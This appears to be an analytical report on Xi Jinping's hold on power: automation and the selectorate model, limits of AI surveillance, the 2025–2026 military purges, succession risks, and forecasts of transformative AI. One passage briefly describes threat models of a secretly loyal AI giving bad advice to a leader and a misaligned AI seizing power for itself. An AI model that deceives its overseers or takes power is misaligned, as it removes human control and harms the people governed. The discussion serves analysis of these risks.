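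These changes would probably not happen at the same time. A leader with automated ministries and a human army would still need generals, and might need them more if dismissed officials protested. The people who controlled the last part of the state to be automated would have a strong bargaining position until that was done.

### Engineers as the new indispensable supporters

AI that replaces clerks and soldiers still needs people to train it, guard its keys, run its data centres and supply its records. If only a few people could do these jobs, they might become the new winning coalition. Zero Trust already depended on such people in a small way, because discipline officials spent many hours labelling unusual records to teach the system what to look for.

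The selectorate model suggests that such supporters could be harder to satisfy than ordinary cadres. If the coalition still has 50 members but only 60 people in the country have the necessary skills, each supporter can still receive 20 units. But a successor would need most of the same people, so a supporter's chance of keeping a place rises from 2.5% to 83%. Someone who changed sides would expect to lose only about 3.3 units a year instead of 19.5. With the same discount factor, the leader would have to pay the coalition at least 857 of the 1,000 units, compared with 506 before.

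Scarce skills don't always bring power, though. Mao's nuclear scientists were hard to replace, but they could not refuse the work. Fifty engineers are also easier to watch than 200 politicians with followers in the provinces, and officials have already stopped some AI specialists from leaving China. Davidson and colleagues would add that AI might take over the engineers' work as well. The engineers' influence could therefore be greatest during the transition, when the leader relies on new systems that still need people to run them.

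Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, expects a less complete change. New industries let a dictator bring in allies who owe their success to him, and these allies can weaken the older elite. Kaire thinks China's AI sector could become such a base for Xi, though it is not yet clear how far this has gone. Xi would still need supporters, but he would have more choice about who they were. This idea fits the system of state contracts and favours better than a prediction of one man ruling through AI. However, no published evidence shows AI founders siding with Xi in a dispute among Party leaders.

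### Surveillance staff, false alarms and missed threats

China's surveillance still relies on people. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point to the neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations that have long reached into everyday life. They also note that recorded protests have kept rising despite the cameras and censorship. Surveillance may have prevented many other protests, so the rise doesn't prove that it failed. But people who are owed wages or have lost their land still have a reason to protest, and they can organise through friends and neighbours.

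Automated systems also miss real threats and flag innocent people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that any system that predicts threats needs a cut-off, and that lowering it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. When threats are rare, even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than real opponents. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. If staff check every name, they lose the speed that made AI attractive, but if they don't, the police will harass thousands of innocent people.

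A system with the same accuracy is much more useful to the inspectors who watch cadres for corruption, because corruption is common. If 100 of 1,000 officials take bribes, it will flag 99 of them and 9 honest colleagues. Plots against a leader are rare, but the group to watch is small. With two plotters in a selectorate of 2,000, the system would probably flag both and about 20 loyal members. A ruthless leader could dismiss all 22, but this would hurt the leader later, when the others realised that loyalty had not protected their colleagues.

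Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the trade-off. They are right that any imperfect system has one, but greater accuracy would make it much cheaper. At 99.99%, the scan of a million people would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000, and AI might do some of the checking too. Their other two objections are harder to meet:

- People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They use coded words, leave their phones at home or meet in person, so yesterday's data become a poor guide.
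- Officials supply much of the data and have careers to protect, so they may hide trouble or exaggerate threats to look vigilant.

Local officials can also use a system for their own purposes. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly switched bank customers' Covid-19 health codes to red, the colour for people who had to quarantine, to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. A leader in Beijing who relied on the health code data would have thought these customers were a health risk and would not have seen the banking scandal.

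### A ruler steered by his own AI

A leader who replaced advisers with AI would still depend on summaries of what was happening in the country, whether people or AI wrote them. One of Zero Trust's researchers told Chen that the system could quickly identify a corrupt official but was not very good at explaining how it reached its conclusions. If the system flags a county clerk, an inspector can check the clerk's bank records. But if an AI system warned Xi that a general was planning a coup, he might have only hours to decide whether to act, and the general's own staff would be best placed to disprove the warning.

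The system might mislead Xi because somebody had designed it to. Davidson and colleagues describe how a secretly loyal system could help its hidden master and give everyone else bad advice. Or the system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could help someone seize power and later take that power for itself. These are claims about future AI, and no public evidence shows that either has happened in a government. But Xi's insistence in July 2026 that AI stay under human control suggests that China's leaders take the general danger seriously.

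Xi could ask several AI systems the same question and compare the answers. That would help if different teams had built them from different data, but systems that share an underlying model may share its faults. He could also keep human specialists with access to the original records and the authority to contradict the AI systems. They would need enough protection to tell him that his preferred system was wrong, which would also let them refuse him.

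## Rumours of Xi's fall and the purges that followed

In the summer of 2025, several commentators abroad wrote that Xi had lost control of the armed forces to their most senior general, Zhang Youxia. The following January the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang, and in September the Party expelled him. Some commentators had given dates in their forecasts, so the episode is a good test of how well outsiders judge who holds power in Beijing. The purges left Xi with only one colleague on the Military Commission, the body that would command any military AI.

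### The claims of 2024 and 2025

Similar rumours had spread in 2022, when social media posts claimed that a coup had deposed Xi. Levine and Costigan called the story baseless in *Xi Jinping's Position is Secure But Growing Gloom Will Have Impact*.

The later wave of rumours began with the plenum of July 2024. According to Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese-language news, believers thought that Xi had a stroke around then and that Zhang had started to take over the army. The Spectator's *Has Xi Jinping been reduced to a figurehead?* retells a version in which Zhang led a coup while Xi was in hospital. Nobody has confirmed that Xi was ill.

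Chang (2025), in *In China’s ‘Intriguing Period,’ Xi Jinping Could Be Deposed*, put much of the case together. Chang had earlier written a book called *The Coming Collapse of China*, and drew partly on messages from other critics of the Party. The evidence that Chang and others offered came to this:

- General He Weidong, the Military Commission's second vice-chairman and supposedly Xi's chief loyalist in uniform, had not appeared in public since 11 March 2025. Several other officers close to Xi had also vanished or lost their posts.
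- The army's newspaper had printed articles in praise of "collective leadership". Xi praised it too, at a ceremony in June for the late Chen Yun, and state television showed no applause.
- Xi made no public appearance between 20 May and 3 June.
- On 11 June, Premier Li Qiang left the Two Establishments and another slogan about Xi, the Two Safeguards, out of a speech that had included them in earlier years.
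- On 30 June the Politburo discussed new regulations for the central commissions. Some commentators said these would limit Xi's power, according to China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*.

Chang concluded that Xi's adversaries had removed He Weidong and that Zhang looked to be in charge. One of Chang's contacts, the retired American general Blaine Holt, said that Zhang did not want to hand control of the army to any civilian.

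The forecasts were more specific than most writing about Chinese politics:

| Who | Forecast in mid-2025 | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory Copley, head of a strategic studies association | Xi had apparently agreed to leave every office, perhaps by August | Xi still held all three posts |
| Blaine Holt | A handover by the next plenum | The plenum met in October 2025 and Xi stayed |
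| Charles Burton, a former Canadian diplomat | Xi could drift into irrelevance, as Mao's successor Hua Guofeng did | Xi was still reporting to plenums for the Politburo and removing its members |
| Willy Lam, a Hong Kong-born analyst | Xi's power was waning, but his top post was safe until the 2027 congress | Right so far about the post |

According to Asia Sentinel's *Analysts Speculate Xi is Losing Power*, Lam also expected Xi to become more of a figurehead. That has not happened. Others doubted the rumours at the time. In July 2025 China Brief reported no visible sign that Xi's authority had eroded, though it described the security apparatus he relied on as fractured.

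### What happened to Zhang and the high command

On 17 October 2025 the Party announced that it had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong and Admiral Miao Hua, the army's former head of political work. Xi had promoted both. The Diplomat's *Glimpses of a Power Struggle Within the Chinese Military High Command* (2025) called Zhang the clear winner.

The Central Committee met three days later. The leadership purged ten full members and four alternates at the meeting, according to Brookings' *Assessing China’s Fourth Plenum*. The Polish research institute OSW reports that 22 of the 33 generals on the committee did not attend. The plenum made General Zhang Shengmin, the army's chief discipline inspector, a vice-chairman of the Military Commission. Zhang Youxia kept his post.

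On 24 January 2026, China announced that Zhang Youxia and General Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff, were under investigation. Zhang, He Weidong and Ma Xingrui, a former Party secretary of Xinjiang, were all sitting Politburo members when they fell, though none sat on its Standing Committee. Nye (2026), in *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*, calls this the most extensive Politburo shake-up since the 1970s.

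The Politburo expelled the two generals on 21 September. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. Loo reported in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026) that the October 2026 plenum then confirmed 33 expulsions, including Ma's. Xinhua reported that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. By then the Military Commission had two active members, down from seven at the start of the term.

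The purge reached far below the commission. M. Taylor Fravel's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, published by CSIS, defines the military leadership as about 176 posts. Since 2022, 101 officers in these posts have lost them or disappeared, affecting about 52% of the posts. The number of confirmed dismissals is lower because the total includes missing officers, some of whom may yet reappear.

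These events are very hard to reconcile with the claim that Zhang controlled the army. If he had, Xi could hardly have removed him without visible resistance, and there was none. Believers could reply that a hidden group removed Zhang too, but that group would have had to leave Xi in every office and let him take the credit. The rumours still survived. Fair Observer's *Xi Jinping's China* reports that after Zhang's arrest, fringe websites showed AI-doctored videos of tanks near Beijing.

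The people who spread the rumours were right that He Weidong had fallen, and they said so months before the Party did. But because he was Xi's man, they wrongly assumed that Xi's enemies must have removed him.

### How often the usual signals have misled

Outsiders judge Chinese politics from a few signals, most of which came up in the 2025 arguments about Xi. The ratings below apply to the events described here, so they are rough.

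| Signal | Record | How often it has misled |
|---|---|---|
| Xi drops out of public view | At least four long gaps since 2012, none followed by a loss of office | Every time |
| Official texts drop a slogan or revive an old one | Missing slogans and praise for collective leadership in 2024 and 2025 came before more purges by Xi | Every time, as a sign of Xi's decline |
| A leader's protégés fall | He Weidong's fall looked like Zhang's victory, and then Zhang fell | Badly, in the most important case |
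| Someone wins a promotion | Observers drew three different conclusions from Zhang Shengmin's rise | Often |
| Unofficial reports say an officer is missing | By the end of the October 2025 plenum, 5 reports had proved right and at least 17 had not | More often than not |
| A name is missing from a list, or out of order | Ma Xingrui's name vanished from a wreath before the Party announced his fall; one of eight alternates passed over for promotion was soon under investigation | Seldom, but on few cases |
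| Attendance at plenums falls | 364 in 2024, 315 in 2025 and 279 in 2026, as expulsions rose | Seldom about scale; no guide to the cause |
| The Party announces an expulsion | Later plenums confirmed the decisions | Not in these cases, but the news comes months late |

Xi's absences are weak evidence of a coup because they have many ordinary causes. In August 2018 he went 19 days without a public appearance, according to SinoInsider's *Xi is ‘Losing Power.’ Or is He?* (2025), and on two days of the 2025 absence state media reported phone calls with the leaders of France and Germany. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, said in 2025 that even a 2% chance of a coup seemed high. If the chance is 2%, and a two-week absence is five times as likely during a coup as at other times, such an absence raises the probability of a coup to only about 9%.

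Readers abroad often misread slogans because they miss the context. SinoInsider, a consultancy strongly critical of the Party, traced the most frequently cited article on collective leadership to a military office in the city of Luohe, which had written it for a local units' section on page eight of the army's newspaper. Xi's own leadership had ordered units to study democratic centralism after the corruption cases of 2023, and had sent a handbook on it to the whole army. Li Qiang's speech in June 2025 omitted at least two slogans about Xi but still called him the core. The October 2026 communiqué introduced "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building", which doesn't prove that Xi had grown stronger since 2025 but shows that the earlier omissions meant little.

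The rules for central commissions were just as ambiguous. They might restrict Xi if they limited the commissions he chairs, but would strengthen him if they made ministries obey those commissions. The existence of the rules doesn't show which effect was intended.

Zhang Shengmin's promotion in October 2025 shows why appointments are hard to interpret. NTD's *Reshuffle Reveals Fragile Balance of Power in China’s Military* described it as a compromise between Xi and Zhang Youxia. Analysts cited in The Standard's *Chinese Communist Party elite body replaces 11 members at key meeting* thought Zhang Shengmin's unusual range of powers reflected Xi's exceptional trust. Brookings noted that Xi had withheld the Politburo seat that normally goes with the job, which suggested limited confidence in him. Zhang Shengmin got the seat a year later, either because Xi had come to trust him or because nobody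 else was left.

The way the Party fills vacancies on the Central Committee offers slightly better clues, because it ranks alternates by the votes they received and normally promotes them in that order. In October 2025 it skipped eight alternates. One was Fang Hongwei, Party secretary of Xi'an, who came under investigation within weeks. But several others were military officers, and the Party may have skipped them simply because Xi distrusted the army as a whole.

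Attendance is the most useful of the early signals, partly because the leadership publishes it and would find it awkward to falsify before hundreds of witnesses. Of the committee's 205 full-member seats, 43 were empty in October 2026. About 24 of these belonged to people whom the Party had removed since the previous plenum. That leaves about 19 members who were absent, which fits the figure of "nearly 20" in IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). Only three of them were formally under investigation, and others may have been ill. Attendance also gave no warning about Zhang Youxia, whom the October 2025 plenum had left in place.

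Most of the better signals are records that the Party has to produce to run its meetings, and these show who remains in office and who has been removed. Observers made their worst mistakes when they used these records to guess who had ordered the removals.

### Control, fear, factions or graft

Experts disagreed about why Zhang fell and what it meant for Xi. *Making sense of Zhang Youxia's downfall* (Jerdén, Johansson and Ledberg, 2026) covers 42 expert analyses from the weeks after the announcement. Twenty-nine attributed his fall to a power struggle, ten to corruption and seven to a policy dispute, with some giving more than one reason. Twenty took it as a sign that Xi was strong, and 20 as a sign that he was weak. The majority for a power struggle is only modest evidence that there was one, because all these experts were interpreting the same few official statements.

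Nye argues that the purges display Xi's absolute control, and that Xi doesn't need to face opposition to carry them out, because removing loyal and powerful people teaches everyone else that nobody is safe. Nye thinks Xi probably let He Weidong and Miao Hua attack Zhang's network, dropped them when Zhang reportedly produced evidence of their crimes, and then dropped Zhang. Mao did something similar when he encouraged Gao Gang to attack Liu Shaoqi in the 1950s, discarded Gao, and later destroyed Liu. The theory fits the order of events in 2025 and 2026 better than any rumour did. But almost any purge would fit it, and the part about Zhang's evidence rests on an unsourced report.

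Fear is a plausible motive too. Zhang, whom Xi had kept on past the usual retirement age in 2022, was a general with his own connections and rare combat experience, and he may have regarded himself as Xi's equal. John Culver, a former American intelligence analyst who also writes in the CSIS collection, thinks Xi had 1989 in mind, when senior officers resisted using force in Beijing. Xi would want an army that obeyed without that hesitation. In March 2026 Xi said that no one in the military may harbour disloyalty to the Party, according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026). A leader can have the power to remove any general and still fear them, so the even split between strength and weakness may be partly a false choice.

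The factional explanation is based on the fact that people fell in clusters. Jamestown Foundation's *Political Purification and Strategic Realignment in the PLA* describes two patronage networks, one around Zhang Youxia and one around He Weidong, and takes the repeated purging of people tied to one or the other as a sign of a struggle between them. It adds that neither network need have been for or against Xi. There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, a study of more than 12,000 appointments, found that a career tie to a general on the Military Commission strongly predicted promotion under Hu but mattered much less under Xi. The purge also spread well beyond officers who had served with He Weidong. And investigators tend to follow the contacts of the first person they arrest, which would produce clusters even without a factional struggle.

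The official explanation is corruption, and the bribes were probably real. Thomas Christensen, another contributor to the CSIS collection, nonetheless calls corruption a red herring, because everyone near the top of the army has paid, taken or tolerated bribes. If he is right, corruption explains why Xi could remove Zhang at any time but not why he chose January 2026. Corruption could still be a real motive, since officers who buy their posts and skim money from weapons contracts may leave Xi with an army that cannot fight. A purge of half the top posts also looks more like a response to a widespread problem than a quarrel with one man.

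A dispute about orders may explain the timing. In January the army's newspaper accused the two generals of having "seriously trampled on" the system that makes Xi responsible for all the commission's work. ISDP's *Command without Trust* interprets this as a charge of disloyalty to Xi's personal command. *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* (Tang, 2026) infers from official statements that Zhang disagreed with Xi about the pace of training for joint operations and openly resisted some directives. *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* (Tang, 2026) reports that the newspaper later tied the case to the army's readiness goal for 2027. But Xinhua's English version of the September announcement mentioned cliques, disloyalty and bribes, and did not repeat the charge about Xi's command. The Party may not have wanted the country to know that its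 top general had been refusing orders.

Poor performance and corruption explain the breadth of the purge better than factional struggle does. Xi's best-supported motive for purging Zhang is that he no longer accepted a general who could slow him down, whether or not Zhang ever planned to challenge him.

### Whether removing his own appointees shows strength

Shortly after the October 2025 plenum, Brookings said it would change its assessment if Xi's closest lieutenants, including Zhang Youxia, began to fall, because this could signal a long-rumoured backlash against Xi. Zhang fell within three months. Over the next nine months, no backlash appeared, the Politburo approved his expulsion, and the Central Committee confirmed it. This is better evidence of Xi's strength than the removal of He Weidong, who may never have been especially close to Xi. Zhang was more likely than anyone to have the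 rank, reputation and contacts needed to resist.

In a similar upheaval between 1989 and 1992, the Military Commission shrank from ten members to four, and six of the seven regional commanders lost their posts. Culver describes a real contest behind these changes, in which Deng's faction defeated one led by Yang Shangkun, then state president, and his half-brother. An outsider in 1990 could not have told who was ahead from the empty seats alone. In the recent purges, by contrast, every known round ended with Xi in place and no rival gaining the vacant posts.

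That makes Xi strong at removing people, but his record of choosing them is much worse. He picked or retained nearly everyone he has since purged, so either he judges people badly or his system ruins them, and Nye thinks his prestige suffers in both cases. He also seems to find it easier to remove commission members than to replace them. The October 2026 plenum could have filled the vacancies but added no new members. The title of ISW's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* sums up both sides of his position.

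Purges do less to make local officials carry out orders, which they still evade. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that officials now face punishment both for mistakes and for inaction, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want.

### What the purges mean for military AI

The army has not published who can change its AI systems or switch them off, so the purges offer only indirect evidence about who controls them. That evidence is clearest on whether senior officers can refuse Xi. Phillip Saunders, in *PLA Watch #17*, describes a common view that the Party used to give the army some autonomy in military matters in exchange for political loyalty. Under that bargain, a vice-chairman who thought an AI system unready could have delayed it on professional grounds. If Tang is right, Zhang did something similar over training and lost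 his career for it. His successors would need unusual courage to tell Xi that an automated targeting system was unsafe.

Xi would also have fewer people to consult. He is a civilian, and Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline and personnel work, so nobody on the commission has experience of running operations. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, argues that the purges replaced the combined judgement of senior officers with one man's, and expects Xi to choose loyalty over competence when he fills the vacancies. Early in 2026 the army, navy, air force, missile force and armed police all had acting commanders. Those who want the permanent job have an incentive to report that a new AI system works even if it doesn't.

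Xi could therefore have complete authority over a military AI system but a poor idea of what it does. After each dismissal, somebody also has to cancel the officer's access and decide who gets it next. Keeping track of who can still get into the system becomes harder when half of the top posts change hands in a few years.

The disorder may be temporary. Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University expects the next generation of commanders to be better educated and more comfortable with technology, and Xi will presumably have vetted them more thoroughly. They could adopt AI faster than Zhang's generation would have. Wuthnow also worries that they would be less able to push back if Xi became overconfident about a war.

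Distrust of his generals could make automation attractive to Xi, since machines that plan operations or fly aircraft would leave him fewer officers whose loyalty he has to check. No published evidence shows that he has drawn this conclusion.

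## Xi's succession and the arrival of transformative AI

The purges left Xi with fewer colleagues who could refuse him, but he is 73 and cannot hold power indefinitely. If transformative AI (AI able to change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives within a few years, Xi will probably be in charge of China. If it takes decades, a successor will be in charge, and nobody outside the leadership knows who that is.

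### Before the 2027 congress

The Party will hold its 21st congress in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74. In November 2026 the Central Committee told 38 electoral units to choose 2,360 delegates by the end of June 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026). According to a longer Xinhua report in Chinese, there must be over 15% more candidates than seats, and officials must check each candidate's integrity and politics. The political check covers whether candidates grasp the importance of the Two Establishments, the formula that makes Xi the Party's core. Anyone who fails the political check is disqualified.

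These delegates choose the Central Committee, which elects the general secretary. Officials will therefore have screened the first group of voters for loyalty to Xi before anyone votes. Xi chaired the meetings that approved the rules, according to Xinhua's *What to know about election of delegates to 21st CPC National Congress* (2026).

Most specialists expect Xi to win a fourth five-year term. In *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, Guoguang Wu (2025) sees no serious challenger. In Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), the China specialist Xulio Ríos also expects Xi to stay, and thinks the lack of an heir makes this more likely but not certain.

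Czin (2025), in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term*, says an heir would be a civilian on the Standing Committee, born in the 1960s or later, who becomes a vice-chairman of the Military Commission. No civilian except Xi has sat on that commission since 2012. The vice presidency used to be another stepping stone, but none of the last three vice presidents sat on the Standing Committee while in office.

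Ding Xuexiang, the senior vice premier who directs the Party's science and technology commission, comes closest to this description. He is 64 and the only member of the Standing Committee young enough to stay on under the informal age limit. Ríos sees no conclusive sign that Xi is preparing Ding for the top job. If Xi serves a full fourth term, Ding will be about 70 when it ends, so Xi may look for someone younger.

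The younger candidates belong to the "seventh generation", officials born in the late 1960s and the 1970s. They could take more than 40% of the seats on the next Politburo, according to ZN.UA (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising The Economist. In *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance*, Wu expects the reshuffle of provincial posts in 2026 and 2027 to speed up their rise. But Xi hardly knows many of them. Czin calls them the protégés of Xi's protégés, and The New York Times' *In China, a forbidden question looms, who leads after Xi?* says they still have to win his trust.

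### Why Xi has reasons not to name an heir

Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* (early 2024) explains the risks of naming an heir. Ambitious officials would start to court the heir and take their cues from him. Even a completely obedient heir would give Xi's critics someone to rally behind in a crisis. Lieutenants Xi had passed over might try to undermine the heir, which could weaken Xi too. After retiring, Xi would depend on the heir for his safety and the survival of his policies, and he might have misjudged the man, just as few people foresaw how Xi himself would rule. According to The New York Times, Xi has said that the Soviet Union made a fatal mistake in picking Mikhail Gorbachev.

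Being the heir is dangerous too. By Czin's count, every heir apparent in the history of the People's Republic except Xi and Hu Jintao ended up dead, purged, arrested or marginalised. An heir who knows this has good reason to build a personal following early, which a dominant leader fears.

Xi's lack of an heir shifts the danger to the Party. Asia Society expects senior leaders to manoeuvre against one another increasingly as Xi ages, in case he dies suddenly. It also expects that the later Xi names a successor, the weaker that successor will be. Mao chose Hua Guofeng five months before dying, and Hua lasted barely two years before Deng outmanoeuvred him. Nye thinks the recent purges have created the conditions for a major succession crisis.

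There are two arguments against this gloomy view. Chun Han Wong's book *Party of One* argues that Xi's project may not survive without a smooth handover, which gives Xi a strong reason to arrange one. *Xi's Forever Purge*, a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by Opinión Global, suggests that Xi hopes to make the choice of successor unimportant, by using constant discipline to keep officials so honest and obedient that the Party could govern well under any leader. Wong is probably right that Xi cares about his legacy, but the harm from delay would fall mainly on others after his death, whereas an heir could threaten him now. Discipline might make officials obey the next leader, but it wouldn't settle who that leader was.

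### If Xi died or fell ill in office

The general secretary convenes the Politburo, which calls the plenum that would elect a successor. The Party charter doesn't say who convenes the Politburo when the post is empty. Asia Society describes one way around the problem:

1. Cai Qi, who runs the Secretariat and the General Office, would probably hear of Xi's death first. He could argue that the Secretariat, as the Politburo's working body, may call a Politburo meeting.
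2. A majority of the Politburo (13 of its 24 members in early 2024) attends and calls a plenum.
3. A majority of the Central Committee's 205 full members (103) attends, and 52 of them elect the new leader.

The General Office also has authority to interpret the rules on these majorities, so Cai could answer objections to his own procedure. But a leader with only 52 votes would be very weak. The winner would also need the support of the army, the security services and the propaganda system, and would want the vote to look unanimous.

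A serious illness could be more confusing than a death. The rules for replacing Xi apply only when his offices fall vacant, and he would still hold them if he were unconscious. According to China Brief, Xi already sends written instructions to some meetings of central commissions instead of attending. Aides who hid his condition could therefore perhaps keep issuing instructions in his name for a while.

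In 2024 Asia Society identified two networks of Xi's followers that might compete. One had ties to Fujian province and included Cai and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The other had ties to Zhejiang province and was led by Premier Li Qiang. The Fujian network looked better placed to use force at the time, but the purges have since removed its two most senior military officers, He Weidong and Miao Hua.

No published rule specifies who would control AI systems in the meantime, so the last two rows of the table are inferences from who runs the systems today. The security officials are those Asia Society listed in 2024.

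| What a contender would want | Who would have it at first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders' bodyguards | Cai Qi, who oversees the Central Guard Bureau | The Beijing Garrison, the army unit that protects the capital, has its own commanders |
| The army | General Zhang Shengmin, the only other active member of the Military Commission | The commission's rules reserve troop operations for the chairman |
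| The police | Wang Xiaohong, minister of public security, and Chen Wenqing, the Party's top security official | Both probably belong to the Fujian network, so its rivals would distrust them |
| The intelligence service | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | His ties are to Li Qiang and Zhejiang |
| Military AI | The officers and technicians with access | They might not know whose orders were valid |
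| Civilian AI models and computing centres | The companies and local governments that run them | Li's ministries, Ding's commission and the internet regulator under Cai could give conflicting orders |

### When forecasters expect such AI

Most forecasters predict when AI will be able to do particular kinds of work, which is easier to check, and few predict transformative AI directly. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a large panel of AI experts gave dates for AGI. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects rapid change much sooner. It revised its forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought them forward sharply. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of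 AI Report predicted "AGI 2027" in October, but Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report did not define AGI.

| Forecast (2026) | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May | AGI: beats 90% of professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% chance before 2100; if it comes, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |
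| *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated coder: the leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code | Two authors' median dates: mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August | Automated coder | One author: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| State of AI Report, October | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
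| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The gap between the first row and the last reflects a disagreement about the speed of progress, not different definitions. The expert panel expects its milestone decades later, even though it is the easier of the two.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the American company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the increase. The forecasts by Lifland's group assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although its members want companies and governments to do so.

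Recent experience nonetheless favours the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with results over 18 months. The median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one such problem in September 2026. But Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment so far, so AI could outperform experts some years before it transforms an economy or an army.

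### The chance that Xi is still in power

A simple calculation combines the two uncertainties. For each year, it multiplies the chance that the AI arrives that year by the chance that Xi is still in power at the end of it, then adds up the results:

P = Σ P(AI arrives in year t) × P(Xi in power at the end of year t)

The example uses these assumptions:

- Death. In the US Social Security Administration's life table, a man's risk of dying within a year is about 3% at age 73, 6% at 80 and 10% at 85. The example starts at 3% in 2027 and raises the risk by a tenth every year, which stays close to the table.
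- Removal or retirement. The example adds 2 percentage points a year. Hua is the only paramount leader whom the Party has pushed out in its 77 years in power, which is about 1.3% a year, and the rest allows for voluntary retirement.
- Early forecast. The AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, the middle of the range given by Lifland and colleagues. If it doesn't, it has a 50% chance in each later year, which is an assumption and not part of their forecast.
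- Late forecast. The expert panel's figures imply a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, because the panel gives AGI only an 80% chance of arriving this century. The example spreads each step evenly over the years.

Xi has a 5% chance of leaving power in 2027, so he has a 95% chance of still being in power at the end of that year. In 2028 the risk of his leaving rises to 5.3%, which lowers his chance of still being in power at the end of the year to 90%. The early forecast gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, so that year adds 50% × 95%, or 47.5 percentage points, to the chance that Xi is in power when it arrives.

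| Years | Xi in power at the end | AI arrives (early) | AI arrives under Xi (early) | AI arrives (late) | AI arrives under Xi (late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2028 | 90% | 25% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2029 | 85% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 2030–2034 | 59% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| 2035–2039 | 35% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| 2040–2050 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2.9% |
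| After 2050 | below 3% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0.1% |
| **Total** | | | **90%** | | **16%** |

Changing the assumptions about Xi or China makes much less difference than changing the AI forecast:

| Change | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 16% |
| Xi's risk of death is half as high | 93% | 22% |
| His yearly risk of removal or retirement is 5% | 85% | 12% |
| He leaves at the end of 2032, after one more term | 89% | 8% |
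| China gets the AI a year after it first arrives | 85% | 14% |

The second row allows for better medical care than most people get. Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China's deferred succession question* (2026) reports that television cameras caught Russian president Vladimir Putin talking to Xi about the more ambitious idea of extending human life as they walked to a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The exchange is evidence of interest in the subject, but not of a treatment or a plan to rule longer. In the example, even halving Xi's risk of death would add only 6 percentage points to the late total.

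Giving the two forecasts equal weight puts the chance at 53%. Todd's record of forecasts that proved too slow is a reason to lean towards the earlier one. Xi is therefore more likely than not to still be in power when such AI arrives, unless governments or companies slow it down.

The removal rate is the weakest input. Asia Society cites research by Milan Svolik showing that insiders toppled two thirds of the dictators who were deposed, but this doesn't show how often dictators are deposed. The multiplication is also valid only if Xi's survival and the arrival of AI are independent, but AI could help Xi keep power, or an AI accident could turn his colleagues against him.

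### Arrival under Xi, in a struggle or under a successor

If transformative AI arrived in the next few years, Xi would probably hold all three of his posts and could set its aims with little open opposition. He would still depend on the people who ran it, and he would have no heir. If the system were built to obey Xi personally, someone would have to take over his access when he died. Choosing that person would in effect mean naming an heir, with the risks he has so far avoided by not doing so.

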